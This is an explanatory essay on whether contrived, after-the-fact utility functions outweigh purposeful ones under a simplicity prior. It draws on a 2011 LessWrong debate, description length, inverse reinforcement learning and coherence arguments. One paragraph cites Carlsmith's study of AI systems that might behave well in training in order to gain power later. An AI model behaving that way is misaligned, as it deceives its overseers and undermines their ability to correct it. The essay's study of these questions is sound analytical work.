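# Can it be proved which utility functions are simplest? Theorems, evidence and definitions

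## The question and the concepts it needs

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome, or each whole history of events, a number for how much an agent prefers it. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use utility functions to describe what an agent wants and to predict what it will do, assuming it acts to get the highest number it can expect. A well-known weakness of this approach is that any behaviour, however aimless, fits some utility function if the function can be written down after watching the agent, so finding one that fits seems to explain nothing. A common reply is that functions made up to fit the behaviour are long and clumsy, so anyone who gives simpler functions more weight in advance can mostly ignore them.

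It is less clear what kind of support that reply has. The reply may be a mathematical truth, provable from definitions, or a fact about people and other agents that can be learned only by observing them. It may also be partly each, or false. Two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, disagreed over this in October 2011. Each stated his position in a few lines, so their exchange is a convenient introduction to the problem.

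### The exchange of October 2011

The argument began in the comments on Goetz's post *Morality is not about willpower* (2011), which held that moral feelings are preferences like any others and enter a person's decisions in the same way as tastes in food or art. The dispute was over an aside in which Goetz wrote that one can always construct a utility function to fit a person's behaviour, whatever goes on in the brain, and can make the fit as close as one likes by adding parameters, apart from some random error. On this view, the function is "a product of (and predictor of) the behavior" rather than its cause.

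A reader objected that theorists had shown otherwise. A utility function can capture an agent's choices only if the agent's preferences obey certain axioms, and the economist Maurice Allais, among others, had found that people's choices between gambles violate these axioms. Tim Freeman replied that some utility function always fits a person's choices, but that for irrational people the functions "start to look ridiculously complex". As a last resort, one can make the function depend on the time, as in his example of a subject with "a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03pm October 8, 2011."

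Richard Kennaway called this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. In the joke, a Texan fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the holes and passes himself off as a marksman. Kennaway objected that assigning 1 to what a system does and 0 to what it does not do gives no information about the system and rules out nothing it might do next. He linked to an earlier comment, apparently his own, that called the device the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", which commenters in the thread shortened to TSUF. A plainer, general name for any utility function made up after the fact to fit behaviour is *contrived utility function*.

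Freeman granted that someone who only wants to predict people can probably do better without utility functions. But he thought that someone who wants to help a person get what they want has to model that person as wanting something. This requires a prior distribution over utility functions, meaning weights given to the candidates before seeing the evidence, and he saw no reason why the usual "universal prior" would not work. He added that under this prior, contrived functions "aren't going to dominate" the functions consistent with the person's behaviour. He had mentioned them only because they make it obvious that at least one function fits.

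Kennaway asked how Freeman knew. If the claim was true, Kennaway said, "it can only be true by being a mathematical theorem", and a theorem would require a mathematical definition of what makes a function contrived. He expected that this could be done, but said he would have to think about it. Freeman did not accept that his claim had to be a theorem. He said it was true in the same sense as "I have hands", as "an informal empirical statement about the world". In his view, people mostly act for purposes that others can make out, though in strange situations this breaks down a bit and the function has to be a bit contrived. He also argued that if contrived functions were the simplest ones that described humans, human behaviour would be random, and it isn't.

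### Utility functions, policies and planners

Freeman's claim uses several technical terms, and a small example can illustrate most of them. A waiter offers a guest a choice between two pieces of fruit three times. The guest chooses an apple over a banana, then a banana over a cherry, then a cherry over an apple.

If these choices express real preferences, no utility function over fruits can fit them. It would need U(apple) > U(banana), U(banana) > U(cherry) and U(cherry) > U(apple), and no three numbers stand in that relation. A function over whole histories has more room, because a history includes the offers as well as the fruit that the guest took. So one can write:

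U(history) = 1 if the guest takes the apple from the first pair, the banana from the second and the cherry from the third; U(history) = 0 otherwise.

The three choices could have gone eight ways. This function assigns 1 to the way the guest chose and 0 to the other seven, so a guest who maximised it would choose as this guest did. The same method gives a contrived utility function for a record of any length, by assigning 1 to what the agent did and 0 to everything else. A function that rewards only the acts recorded up to a stated time and does not depend on anything later is a *table utility function*.

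A *policy* is the complete rule by which an agent's past observations and acts determine its next act, so it also covers offers the waiter never made. "Take whichever fruit the waiter names first" is a policy that agrees with all three choices. So is "apple over banana, banana over cherry, cherry over apple, in whatever order they come". If the waiter next offers an apple or a cherry, in that order, the first policy picks the apple and the second picks the cherry. Three fruits make six ordered pairs, and the record shows the guest's choice for only three of them. Even among policies that ignore the past, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 therefore agree with the record. If policies can also change after some number of offers, infinitely many agree with it.

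Each policy has a contrived *copying utility function*, which assigns 1 to histories in which the agent follows the policy exactly and 0 to all others. Unlike a table, this function implies a choice on the fourth offer, but only because the policy it contains already specifies one.

Another commenter in the 2011 thread, kjmiller, suspected that Freeman had confused utility functions with policies, because what Freeman called a utility function looked a lot more like a policy. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, a policy can assign any act to any situation and can be as complicated as one likes. A utility function in that field usually assigns numbers only to states of the world, so an observer who has seen a few choices can estimate it and predict what the agent will do in new situations. Freeman answered that when the agent is a human, the state is the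 whole universe, which includes clocks, so a function of states can still depend on the time.

Kennaway objected to the name for a different reason. In the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the usual foundation for expected utility, a utility function applies to lotteries over outcomes as well as to outcomes. Its values therefore have to fill an interval, so a function with only the values 0 and 1 does not qualify. In the claim about priors, the term has the looser sense of any rule that assigns numbers to outcomes or histories. Lotteries are then valued by averaging, so an even chance of a history worth 1 or a history worth 0 is worth one half.

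A *planner* is the procedure that turns a utility function, together with beliefs about the environment, into a policy. Suppose the guest's utility function adds one point for every ripe piece of fruit he eats, and he believes that the waiter always names the riper piece first. A planner that picks the act with the highest expected utility will then produce the policy of taking the first-named fruit. If the guest believed instead that the waiter names the riper piece last, the same planner and utility function would produce the opposite policy. Planners can also differ in how many steps ahead they look, and one meant to resemble a human being would have to make mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting acts, not the utility function, beliefs or planner that produced them.

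The guest's three choices now have at least four explanations, and they disagree about the fourth offer.

| Explanation | What earns the points | Choice if the waiter offers an apple, then a cherry |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for ripe fruit, with the belief that the waiter names the riper piece first | Each ripe piece eaten | Apple |
| Table utility function | The three recorded choices | Either |
| Copying utility function for "take the first-named" | Following that policy at every offer | Apple |
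| Copying utility function for the circular ranking | Following that policy at every offer | Cherry |

### Why anyone wants a prior over utility functions

All four explanations fit the record perfectly, so we can't use the record to choose between them. The choice matters to a waiter who wants to bring the right fruit tomorrow, and to anyone who hopes to build a machine that infers what people want from what they do, though not to someone who only wants to describe the past meal.

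Freeman had this second purpose in mind, as did other writers. The LessWrong post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* describes the plainest version of the plan, which is to plug an unknown utility function U into a mathematically clean optimiser and search for the simplest U that best explains the recorded inputs and outputs of human beings. The optimiser serves as the planner. The post's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights all computable environments by their simplicity and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. The post offers this plan only as a naive first attempt and rejects it immediately, on the ground that the best-fitting U would have to model more than it was meant to.

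*UCaRtMaAI paper* (Freeman, 2007), a mailing-list message, relies on simplicity in the same way. Its writer, also named Tim Freeman, may well be the commenter of 2011. The computer scientist Wei Dai had asked how an AI told "please get an apple for me" would know what the person really wanted it to do, including whether to buy the apple or pick it, and at which store. Freeman replied that the answer depends on the AI's simplest explanations.

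By Bayes' rule, the weight of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. If two utility functions, each with its planner and beliefs, both made the observed choices certain, the ratio between their weights does not change. The prior alone therefore determines the relative weights of explanations that fit perfectly, until new choices distinguish between them. An observer who began with equal weights for the circular ranking and the taste for ripe fruit would still have equal weights after all three offers.

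### Description length and the universal prior

Favouring simple functions requires a measure of simplicity. The usual choice is *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. For example, a record might list a thousand choices between a first-named and a second-named fruit. If the guest always took the first, a very short program can print the record, since it only needs the number 1,000 and an instruction to repeat one symbol. If the guest tossed a fair coin each time, the shortest program will almost certainly be about a thousand bits long, because there is no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain the record more or less verbatim. This follows from a counting argument. There are 2^1000 possible records but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one record in a thousand has a program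 more than ten bits shorter than the record itself.

For a utility function, the program takes a description of a history and returns a number. A table utility function's program must contain either the recorded acts or a shorter program that generates them. A copying utility function's program must contain the policy. The program for the taste for ripe fruit needs a counter and a way to recognise ripe fruit in the description.

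The length of that last program depends on the programming language. The *reference machine* is the universal computer, in effect the language, used to measure description length. The taste for ripe fruit takes about a line to describe on a machine with a built-in instruction for "ripe", but a test for ripeness could take many pages on a machine that receives histories as lists of atom positions. Putting an interpreter in front of a program lets it run on a different machine, so changing machines lengthens the description of any x by at most the length of the interpreter. That length is the same for every x, but it can be large.

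The *universal prior* gives each computable object a weight of about 2^(−n), where n is its description length in bits. This is the chance of producing a particular n-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a function whose description is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of its weight, and one whose description is thirty bits longer has about a billionth. To keep the total weight from exceeding 1, theorists use a code in which no program is the beginning of another.

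Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, applies this prior to utility functions. One draws a random program that maps the description of an outcome to a rational number, with weight 2^(−K(U)) for the function U. The entry calls this the obvious measure but lists reasons one might amend it. Some programs never halt, so they never return a number. Almost all of the weight falls on extremely simple programs. Some functions may also be impossible for any physical agent to pursue, or too hard to compute with, so one might want to exclude them.

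Arbital also distinguishes its random utility function from two other things. The first is a function that gives every distinguishable outcome its own random number between 0 and 1, which would be far too complicated for anybody to optimise. The second is the utility function of an existing agent picked at random. The weights in Arbital's prior follow from the lengths of programs, not from which agents exist, so a function may have a large weight even if no creature has ever had it.

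We can now define Freeman's word "dominate" precisely. A class of utility functions *dominates* if it holds most of the total weight among the functions consistent with the behaviour, meaning those under which the observed acts are optimal. Whether a class dominates therefore depends on how many of its functions fit the behaviour as well as on how long each one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the taste for ripe fruit takes 120 bits and a certain contrived function takes 150. The first has 2^30 times the weight of the second, a little over a billion times. But if about a billion contrived functions of 150 bits fit the guest's choices, together they weigh about as much as the taste for ripe fruit, and two billion would outweigh it.

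### What would count as a theorem, and what as evidence

A theorem of the kind Kennaway asked for would fix a reference machine (or a class of them), a planner, and a definition of "contrived". It would then bound the weight of the contrived functions consistent with a given behaviour, as a fraction of the weight of all functions consistent with it. If that fraction is below one half, contrived functions do not dominate. The theorem might cover every computable policy or only policies of a certain type, and it might hold from the first act or only once the record is long enough. It would apply even to agents that nobody has met, and no observation of guests and waiters could overturn it. A theorem could equally well prove that contrived functions do dominate, for some definitions or for all reasonable ones.

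An empirical argument would start with recorded choices. One could write a purposeful utility function and a contrived one as programs in the same language, check that both fit the choices of some group of people, and compare the programs' lengths. One could also fit both functions to the first half of the recorded choices and see which better predicts the second half. Both tests are empirical because their results could go against Freeman. A favourable result would hold for the people in the sample and others like them, given the chosen language.

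Freeman's own argument in the thread combines an empirical claim with a mathematical one. The empirical claim is that human behaviour is not random, which we learn by observing people. The mathematical claim is that human behaviour would have to be random if contrived functions were its simplest descriptions. This is a claim about programs and their lengths, and once the terms are defined, somebody could try to prove it or look for a counterexample.

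## The case for requiring a theorem, and what it must define

Kennaway's view is easiest to defend if we write out the fraction that his theorem would have to bound. For an observed behaviour b, it is:

share = (total weight of the contrived functions consistent with b) / (total weight of all functions consistent with b)

Freeman claims that this share is below one half. Both totals may cover infinitely many functions, but neither can exceed 1, because the whole prior sums to at most 1. If the functions apply to whole histories, the denominator is also above zero, since a table utility function fits any finite record. The share therefore has a definite value once the reference machine, the planner and the definition of "contrived" are fixed, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

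Freeman compared his claim to "I have hands". Someone who doubts that they have hands can look. But watching a guest choose fruit does not show how long the shortest programs that fit his choices are, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a sum over infinitely many programs. Observation affects the fraction only by supplying b. Further watching makes b longer, which gives a new fraction with an equally definite value.

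In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the extreme case of an observer who already knows a person's complete policy and environment and tries to infer their reward function. In reinforcement learning, this is the usual name for a utility function that gives points at each step. The observer can predict every act and has nothing left to learn by watching. Many combinations of reward function and planner still fit the policy, and only a calculation can determine which are simplest.

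This argument does not tell us whether Freeman was right, since the share could turn out to be nine tenths. The share may also be hard to calculate. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so a theorem would probably give upper and lower bounds instead of an exact figure. A more basic difficulty, which Kennaway saw when he asked for a definition, is that the share has no value until someone defines "utility function", "fitting" and "contrived". Defining them takes six choices, which can make "contrived functions do not dominate" true, false or meaningless.

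### What the function assigns numbers to

A utility function can assign numbers to states of the world, to outcomes or to whole histories of acts and observations. The difference matters for the guest who chose in a circle. If the outcomes are just the three fruits, no function rates each of his choices above the alternative. The share is then zero divided by zero, so Freeman's claim does not apply to this guest.

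Suppose instead that an outcome is a fruit together with the fruit he turned down. "An apple instead of a banana" then differs from "an apple instead of a cherry", and a function can assign 1 to the three combinations he chose and 0 to their opposites. That function fits the circle, but no function over these outcomes can express "take whichever fruit the waiter names first", because the outcome doesn't include the order in which the waiter names them. A function over whole histories can express that rule or any other. The domain therefore determines how many contrived functions exist.

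It can also change how long a function is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any reward function of a state, an act and the next state can be averaged over the possible next states to give one that depends only on the state and the act. Suppose the guest gets a point whenever the fruit he picks is sweet, and seven apples in ten are sweet. The averaged version gives him 0.7 points for picking an apple. Both versions lead to the same choices, but the program for the averaged one must include the odds of sweetness, which the original leaves to the description of the environment.

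Kennaway's objection that a function with only the values 0 and 1 cannot be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is also about the domain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a utility function represents an agent's preferences between lotteries if the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Kennaway was right that the values of lotteries then fill an interval, but the function itself only has to assign values to outcomes. A lottery's value is its expected utility, which here is its chance of producing a history worth 1 and can be any number between 0 and 1.

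Since only that chance matters, the resulting preferences also satisfy the theorem's four axioms:

- any two lotteries are comparable, since one chance is higher than the other or they are equal;
- the ranking cannot go in a circle;
- some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as any lottery between them;
- mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

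The earlier comment that Kennaway linked to had anticipated this reply. It argued that averaging doesn't work because people can hold lotteries in the real world, and the function assigns 0 or 1 to every history in which they do. But an ordinary raffle ticket is also worth either the prize or nothing after the draw, and it is still worth something in between beforehand. A smaller difficulty is that nobody can offer the guest a coin toss over whether his history will be one in which he followed his policy, because the offer would be part of the history and the policy would already dictate his answer. No choice could therefore reveal most of these preferences between lotteries. This makes the function less useful, but it is still a utility function in the theorem's sense.

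### When two functions count as the same

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant changes no preference, even between lotteries. For example, a guest who gets one point for each ripe piece of fruit makes the same choices as one who gets ten points for each and five more regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity harmless and call it "representational" unidentifiability, a term they take from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016).

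Anyone adding up weights must decide how to count rescaled versions of a function, because each version is a separate function with its own weight. One solution is to count only one standard version from each set of rescaled versions. A short program can go through the finite histories in a fixed order, shift the function so that the first history gets 0, and rescale it so that the first history with a different value gets 1 or −1. Because the same program works for every function that is not constant, the standard version is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest version.

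If the record contains gambles, two functions can rank the outcomes in the same order and still differ on a choice, so a shared ranking isn't enough to treat them as the same. Suppose one function gives 2 points for an apple, 1 for a banana and 0 for a cherry, and another gives 4, 1 and 0. They agree on every choice between two fruits, but they differ on the choice between a banana and an even chance of an apple or a cherry. Under the first function, both options are worth 1, while under the second the gamble is worth 2 and the banana 1.

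Merging all functions that lead the planner to the same policy would go too far, because it would merge functions whose simplicity we want to compare. For example, if the guest believes that the waiter names the riper piece first, a taste for ripe fruit and the copying utility function for "take the first-named" produce the same policy, so they would count as one function.

### When a function fits the behaviour

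Under weak consistency, a function fits if no other acts would have done better than the observed ones. Under strict consistency, all other acts must do worse. This difference can decide the whole question because of the *constant utility function*, which gives every history the same number. An agent with this function has no reason to prefer any act, so whatever it does is optimal. Amin and Singh write that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward function is not constant, and that researchers have known this since they first formulated the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this a well-known example and credits it to Ng and Russell (2000).

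The constant function, whose program ignores the history and returns 0, is also among the simplest. If that program takes 10 bits and the taste for ripe fruit takes 120 (both figures are invented), the constant function has 2^110 times the weight, however the guest behaves. Nobody made it up to fit this guest, so it is not contrived in the ordinary sense. How people behave hardly affects whether Freeman's claim is true under weak consistency. If we leave the constant function out of the contrived class, the claim is very probably true, but only because indifference outweighs everything else, including every recognisable purpose. If we count it as contrived, the claim is very probably false.

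Excluding the constant function by name would leave others like it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a reward function "trivial" if every policy gets the same score under it, and notes that the zero function is only one example. If the waiter always makes three offers, a function that gives a point for each offer is also trivial, since the guest ends with three points whatever he eats.

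Strict consistency excludes all of these functions as long as the guest has a real choice, but it also excludes some true explanations. Suppose a guest who cares only about ripeness is offered two equally ripe pears and takes the one on the left. A function that scores only ripeness gives both pears the same score, so it doesn't strictly fit the choice. A function that fits must also favour the left, or that particular pear at that moment. Strict consistency, which is meant to exclude empty functions, therefore makes contrived ones more likely.

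A possible compromise is to assume that an agent with several equally good acts takes each of them some of the time, so that an act it never takes must be worse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* examines policies of this type and concedes that the assumption may be demanding. We can't tell from a short record whether the guest would never choose an act or just hasn't chosen it yet. The paper also assumes that the policy depends only on which acts are optimal. Without this, the way an agent breaks ties could encode extra information. For instance, a guest who didn't care which of two fruits he got could take the first with a probability whose endless decimals encoded his whole reward function.

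### Whether "contrived" describes a program or a function

Suppose a guest took the first-named fruit at each of a thousand offers. One programmer writes a program that stores a table of a thousand entries, each reading "first", and returns 1 if the guest's acts match the table. Another writes a one-line program that returns 1 if the guest takes the first-named fruit at each of the first thousand offers. The programs look very different but compute the same function, since they return the same number for every history.

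If "contrived" describes the program, the long table is contrived, and the single line that computes the same function perhaps isn't. Tables then get little weight, but only because of how someone wrote them. The function itself still has the weight of its shortest program, which is the weight that matters in Freeman's claim. If "contrived" describes the function, both programs are contrived or neither is, and the definition must refer only to the numbers the function assigns. The definitions of table and copying utility functions do this.

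But a definition of that kind no longer captures the fallacy Kennaway described, which was attaching a utility function to behaviour after the event. A function contains no information about when it was written down. Suppose a guest has vowed always to take whatever the waiter names first and cares about nothing else. His real utility function is the copying utility function for that policy, and he could have written it down before dinner. Under a theorem about copying functions, his vow would still count as contrived. A mathematician has to accept some mismatch like this or find a better definition.

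### One function or a whole class

Freeman made two similar-sounding claims in the thread, that contrived functions would not "dominate" under the universal prior and that the simplest utility functions that describe humans would not be contrived. Either can be true without the other, because the first is about the total weight of a class and the second is about its simplest members.

In the earlier example, the taste for ripe fruit took 120 bits and each contrived function took 150. If 2^40 contrived functions of that length fit the guest's choices, their combined weight is 2^(−110), which is 1,024 times the weight of the taste for ripe fruit. Freeman would then be right about which function is simplest but wrong about which class has more total weight.

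A claim about the "typical" member of a class is different again, and it is hard to make precise. For any given length, say a million bits, only finitely many functions have shorter descriptions, so all but finitely many members of an infinite class need descriptions at least that long. This holds whether the functions are purposeful or contrived. The members of an infinite class cannot all be equally likely to be picked, so the claim needs weights. The universal prior gives the most weight to members with short descriptions, so under it the typical member may have a description little longer than the simplest member's.

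In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. One argument he considers is that training favours simple goals. He warns against using "simpler" to mean only "more probable beforehand", which he calls "trivial simplicity". In his example, each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" then counts as simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because about half the townspeople fit the first description and far fewer fit the second. Occam's razor, by contrast, is the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simpler by an independent measure are more likely.

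Description length is an independent measure of this kind, though it depends on the reference machine, as Carlsmith also points out. A function of 150 bits is therefore complex in a substantive sense. The contrived functions in the last example have a total weight of 2^(−110), so the hypothesis "the guest's function is contrived" could be said to have a complexity of only 110 bits, but this would be simplicity in a trivial sense. The hypothesis is relatively probable because it covers so many functions, even though each is longer than the purposeful alternative. Carlsmith warns against confusing these two senses in arguments about AI goals, where a large class may be probable without any of its members being simple.

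He also describes a legitimate connection between the size of a class and simplicity. If many different goals would do, a short one is more likely to be among them, so the simplest goal in a large class may well be simpler than the simplest goal in a small one. One would then make a substantive comparison between individual programs, the simplest in each class, without considering total weight.

### Whether the planner is given or must be inferred

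So far the planner has been part of the set-up, and only the utility function needed describing. But people make mistakes, and an observer doesn't know how well a person plans. If the observer has to infer the planner too, the candidates are pairs of a planner and a utility function, and each pair's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes both. The same applies to beliefs, such as the guest's belief about which piece the waiter names first. If the observer doesn't take that belief for granted, describing it adds bits to the program.

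Armstrong and Mindermann show how much this changes. They prove that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner leads from the one to the other. The proof takes a line. Let the planner ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy. They call this planner "indifferent". They also build three pairs that fit any policy, and for a guest who always takes the first-named fruit these would be:

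| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Take the first-named fruit, whatever the reward function | Zero for everything |
| Take the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking the first-named fruit, 0 for anything else |
| Take the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking the first-named fruit, 0 for anything else |

The reward function in the middle row is a step-by-step version of the copying utility function. In the top row, the planner contains the policy and the reward function is zero. This brings back the constant function in a form that strict consistency does not rule out, because the indifferent planner outputs only the observed policy and so leaves no ties. The word "contrived" must now apply to the pair, because the zero reward function is ordinary and only its planner was made up to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that pairs like these are close to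 the simplest that fit, for languages they consider reasonable. They also argue that the pairs people would recognise as sensible are longer, but state this only as a conjecture.

Fixing the planner in advance avoids all this, but the choice of planner affects which utility functions fit. If the planner always finds the best act, a single act that isn't best under a utility function rules that function out. A common alternative in machine learning is a "noisily rational" planner, which chooses acts with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value. Mistakes are then unlikely but possible, so utility functions can fit behavior to different degrees.

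This planner also weakens the case for the constant function. If every act has the same value, the planner picks between two fruits with equal probability, so the constant function gives any particular record of n choices a probability of 2^(−n) and loses one bit per choice. With the figures above, its 110-bit lead over the taste for ripe fruit disappears after about 110 offers, as long as that taste makes the guest's choices almost certain. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a noisily rational planner is a poor model of people who make the same mistake again and again, because an observer who uses it will interpret the repeated mistake as a preference.

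### Why Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof

Suppose someone has made all six choices and defined "contrived" by the numbers a function assigns. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, then seems to raise another obstacle. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

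No program can always determine whether another program computes a copying utility function, and the proof is short. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, computes a known copying function. If P runs forever, the new program never returns a number, so it computes no utility function. A program that could always identify copying functions would therefore let us determine whether any program P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

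A theorem about total weight does not need such a sorter. For example, no program can separate all the programs that eventually stop from those that never do, but the total weight of those that stop is still a definite number between 0 and 1, and mathematicians have proved a good deal about it. One can also prove bounds on the weight of a class without a complete list of its members. To prove that contrived functions weigh at least 2^(−150), one could write down a single 150-bit program and prove that it computes a contrived function. Rice's theorem allows such proofs about individual programs.

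One can also compare two classes without working out which functions belong to which. Suppose a fixed instruction, c bits long, turns every contrived function that fits the behaviour into a purposeful one that also fits, and never turns two different functions into the same one. Each resulting purposeful function is at most c bits longer than the contrived function it came from, so the purposeful functions have at least 2^(−c) times the total weight of the contrived ones. A proof of this kind applies to every program, including those that no computer could classify.

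Rice's theorem does limit what someone could build. A machine that used the universal prior could not check each candidate and discard all the contrived ones. It could not even discard every program that never returns a number, an amendment to the prior that Arbital mentions. But if every program in the chosen language is certain to finish and there are only finitely many possible histories, a machine can run each program on every history and record the complete function. And if "contrived" describes the text of a program, such as whether it contains a table above a certain size, Rice's theorem does not apply, though the definition then has the weakness of the thousand-entry table.

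## The case for treating the claim as empirical

Freeman's argument of 2011 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People mostly act for purposes that other people can make out.
2. If contrived functions were the simplest utility functions that fit people's behaviour, that behaviour would be random.
3. People's behaviour is not random.
4. So the simplest utility functions that fit people's behaviour are not contrived.

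Premises 1 and 3 are observations, while premise 2 is the mathematical claim, which the proofs about copying utility functions will test. Premise 2 is appealing partly because its converse is true. If the guest tosses a coin for every fruit, a function that strictly fits his choices almost certainly has to contain something like a table. That doesn't establish premise 2, which is that contrived functions are the simplest only when behaviour is random.

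Observation is a good way to establish premise 3. To show that a record isn't random, one only has to find a much shorter program that prints it, which is easy if the record is of a guest who orders coffee every morning for a year. Showing that a record is random would mean ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for that.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is stronger than premise 3, since a clock's hands don't move at random but a clock doesn't want anything. Premise 1 could support the conclusion without premise 2 if every purpose people can recognise had a short program. But people immediately recognise a wish to be polite, and nobody has written a short program for politeness. Freeman's exception for strange situations also makes his claim partly a matter of degree.

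### When a good fit is a discovery

A comment in the LessWrong thread *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this* gives another reason to regard the claim as empirical. It says that utility functions were originally a way to describe preferences compactly, so stating someone's utility function should take fewer words than listing their preferences. Whether the utility function is in fact shorter depends on the preferences.

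Suppose the guest chooses once between every two of 20 fruits. That makes 190 choices, with 2^190 possible combinations. There are only about 2^61 ways to rank 20 fruits, so if he chose at random, the chance that some utility function over fruits would strictly fit all his choices is about 2^(−129). If one does fit, we have learned something about him, and we can write down all his choices in about 61 bits instead of 190. The fit can also fail, as it did for the guest who chose in a circle.

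With a function over whole histories, the fit cannot fail, so finding one is no discovery. Finding a short one might still be.

### Simple goals and simple policies

A commenter in the same thread, apparently Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, developed this idea. He granted that utility functions over histories can justify any behaviour, and that it might therefore be better to reason about policies directly. But he pointed out that someone who expects agents to have simple goals and beliefs will make different predictions from someone who expects them to have simple policies. On his reading, someone who combines utility theory with a simplicity prior is making the empirical claim that simple utility functions will tend to explain the behaviour of highly capable agents.

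The difference shows up in new situations. Suppose the guest has taken the first-named fruit every evening for a month, then overhears a new waiter say that he always names the riper piece last. If the guest has the simple policy "take the first-named", he will carry on as before, but if he wants ripe fruit and believes the waiter, he will now take the last-named.

Demski expected goals and beliefs to predict behaviour better than policies do in unusual situations where people have time to think. He reasoned that people describe each other's behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs as well as habits and norms, and probably wouldn't mention goals and beliefs if habits and norms predicted it well enough. This evidence is indirect, since people might also talk about goals to praise, blame or excuse each other. Prediction is still the right test, and a 2011 comment on *Morality is not about willpower*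 applied it to a function that gives infinite utility to whatever a person does and zero to everything else. According to the comment, this function technically predicts the person's acts but is so overfitted (moulded to the data it was meant to explain) that it is practically useless.

Demski was answering a commenter who agreed that simple goals generalise better than simple policies, but thought this favoured the everyday notion of a goal. Many people have goals that are moral rules about acts, such as "never lie", and utility theory makes these look very complicated. Demski replied that simple policies often describe such people better, because their rules classify acts as good or bad. His position was more modest than Freeman's. He assumed as a first approximation that agents have simple policies, and would turn to simple utility functions and beliefs in the many cases where that approximation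 works badly.

### Why capable agents might have simple utility functions

Demski said he wasn't sure what argument supported his empirical claim. He ruled out the usual *coherence arguments*, which try to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards. For example, suppose a guest has an apple, and prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. He might pay a penny each time to swap his fruit for one he prefers, and after three swaps he would have his apple back and three pence less.

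But this guest also has a copying utility function, and by that function he has lost nothing. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines Rohin Shah's similar objection that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function, and finds it broadly correct, though its author later lost confidence in two of the definitions the post relies on.

Coherence arguments may still identify real pressures on agents. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes three: an agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, its designers or a selection process may favour coherence, and coherent agents may have an advantage in competition with others. These pressures can exist without anyone knowing the arguments. A comment in the thread on Dutch books describes how the incentive to reform one's preferences might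 work in a single mind. Someone who keeps switching between an apple, a banana and a cherry while deciding wastes time thinking, and would do better to treat the three as equally good and look for something better.

These pressures favour consistent preferences, which need not be simple. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* suggests that if an agent contains an explicit representation of its utility function, that function must be relatively simple, and that simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. But an agent need not contain such a representation. According to the post, there is little reason to assume that every agent has a preference ordering over outcomes. Its examples of agents include a robot that only twitches and a policy of acting at random.

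*Contra "Strong Coherence"* makes the rival empirical claim that coherence shapes people's malleable values without replacing them with a single ranking to maximise. It quotes the commenter TurnTrout, who compares utility to a measuring stick. Someone who likes dogs and diamonds can use the stick to avoid plans that waste the means of getting more of either, but doesn't thereby acquire one utility function for every situation. If this is right, a single fixed goal should predict people's choices worse than a set of values that depend on context. Data on human and machine choices can help decide between the two views.

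### Agents that act partly at random

Some agents have a simple mechanism but no simple utility function. *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, argues that if a non-negligible share of an agent's acts are random, any simple utility function an observer proposes will eventually fail to fit one of them. The longer the agent runs, the more complex a function has to be to fit everything it has done.

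Suppose the guest usually takes the riper fruit but, at random, takes the other one a tenth of the time. A short program with a random number generator can imitate him. If he makes 100 exceptions in 1,000 offers, however, a utility function that fits every choice must encode which offers were the exceptions. There are about 2^464 ways to choose 100 offers out of 1,000, so the function needs roughly 464 bits in addition to those that describe his preference for riper fruit, and it will need more as the record grows.

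Ngo expected people to reply that we need a theory of imperfect agents anyway, and that such a theory could describe this guest as maximising a simple function but acting at random a certain percentage of the time. In the terms used here, this replaces the perfect planner with one that makes mistakes. If the planner picks the riper fruit with probability 0.9, it gives the record a probability of 0.9^900 × 0.1^100, or about 2^(−469). The perfect planner makes the record certain, but only with a utility function that is about 464 bits longer. The explanations therefore have similar weights, apart from the bits each needs for details such as the error rate. They differ over whether the exceptions were mistakes or what the guest wanted, and simplicity hardly distinguishes between them. New choices can distinguish between them, because the longer utility function lists no exceptions after the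 thousandth offer, so the next exception will refute it.

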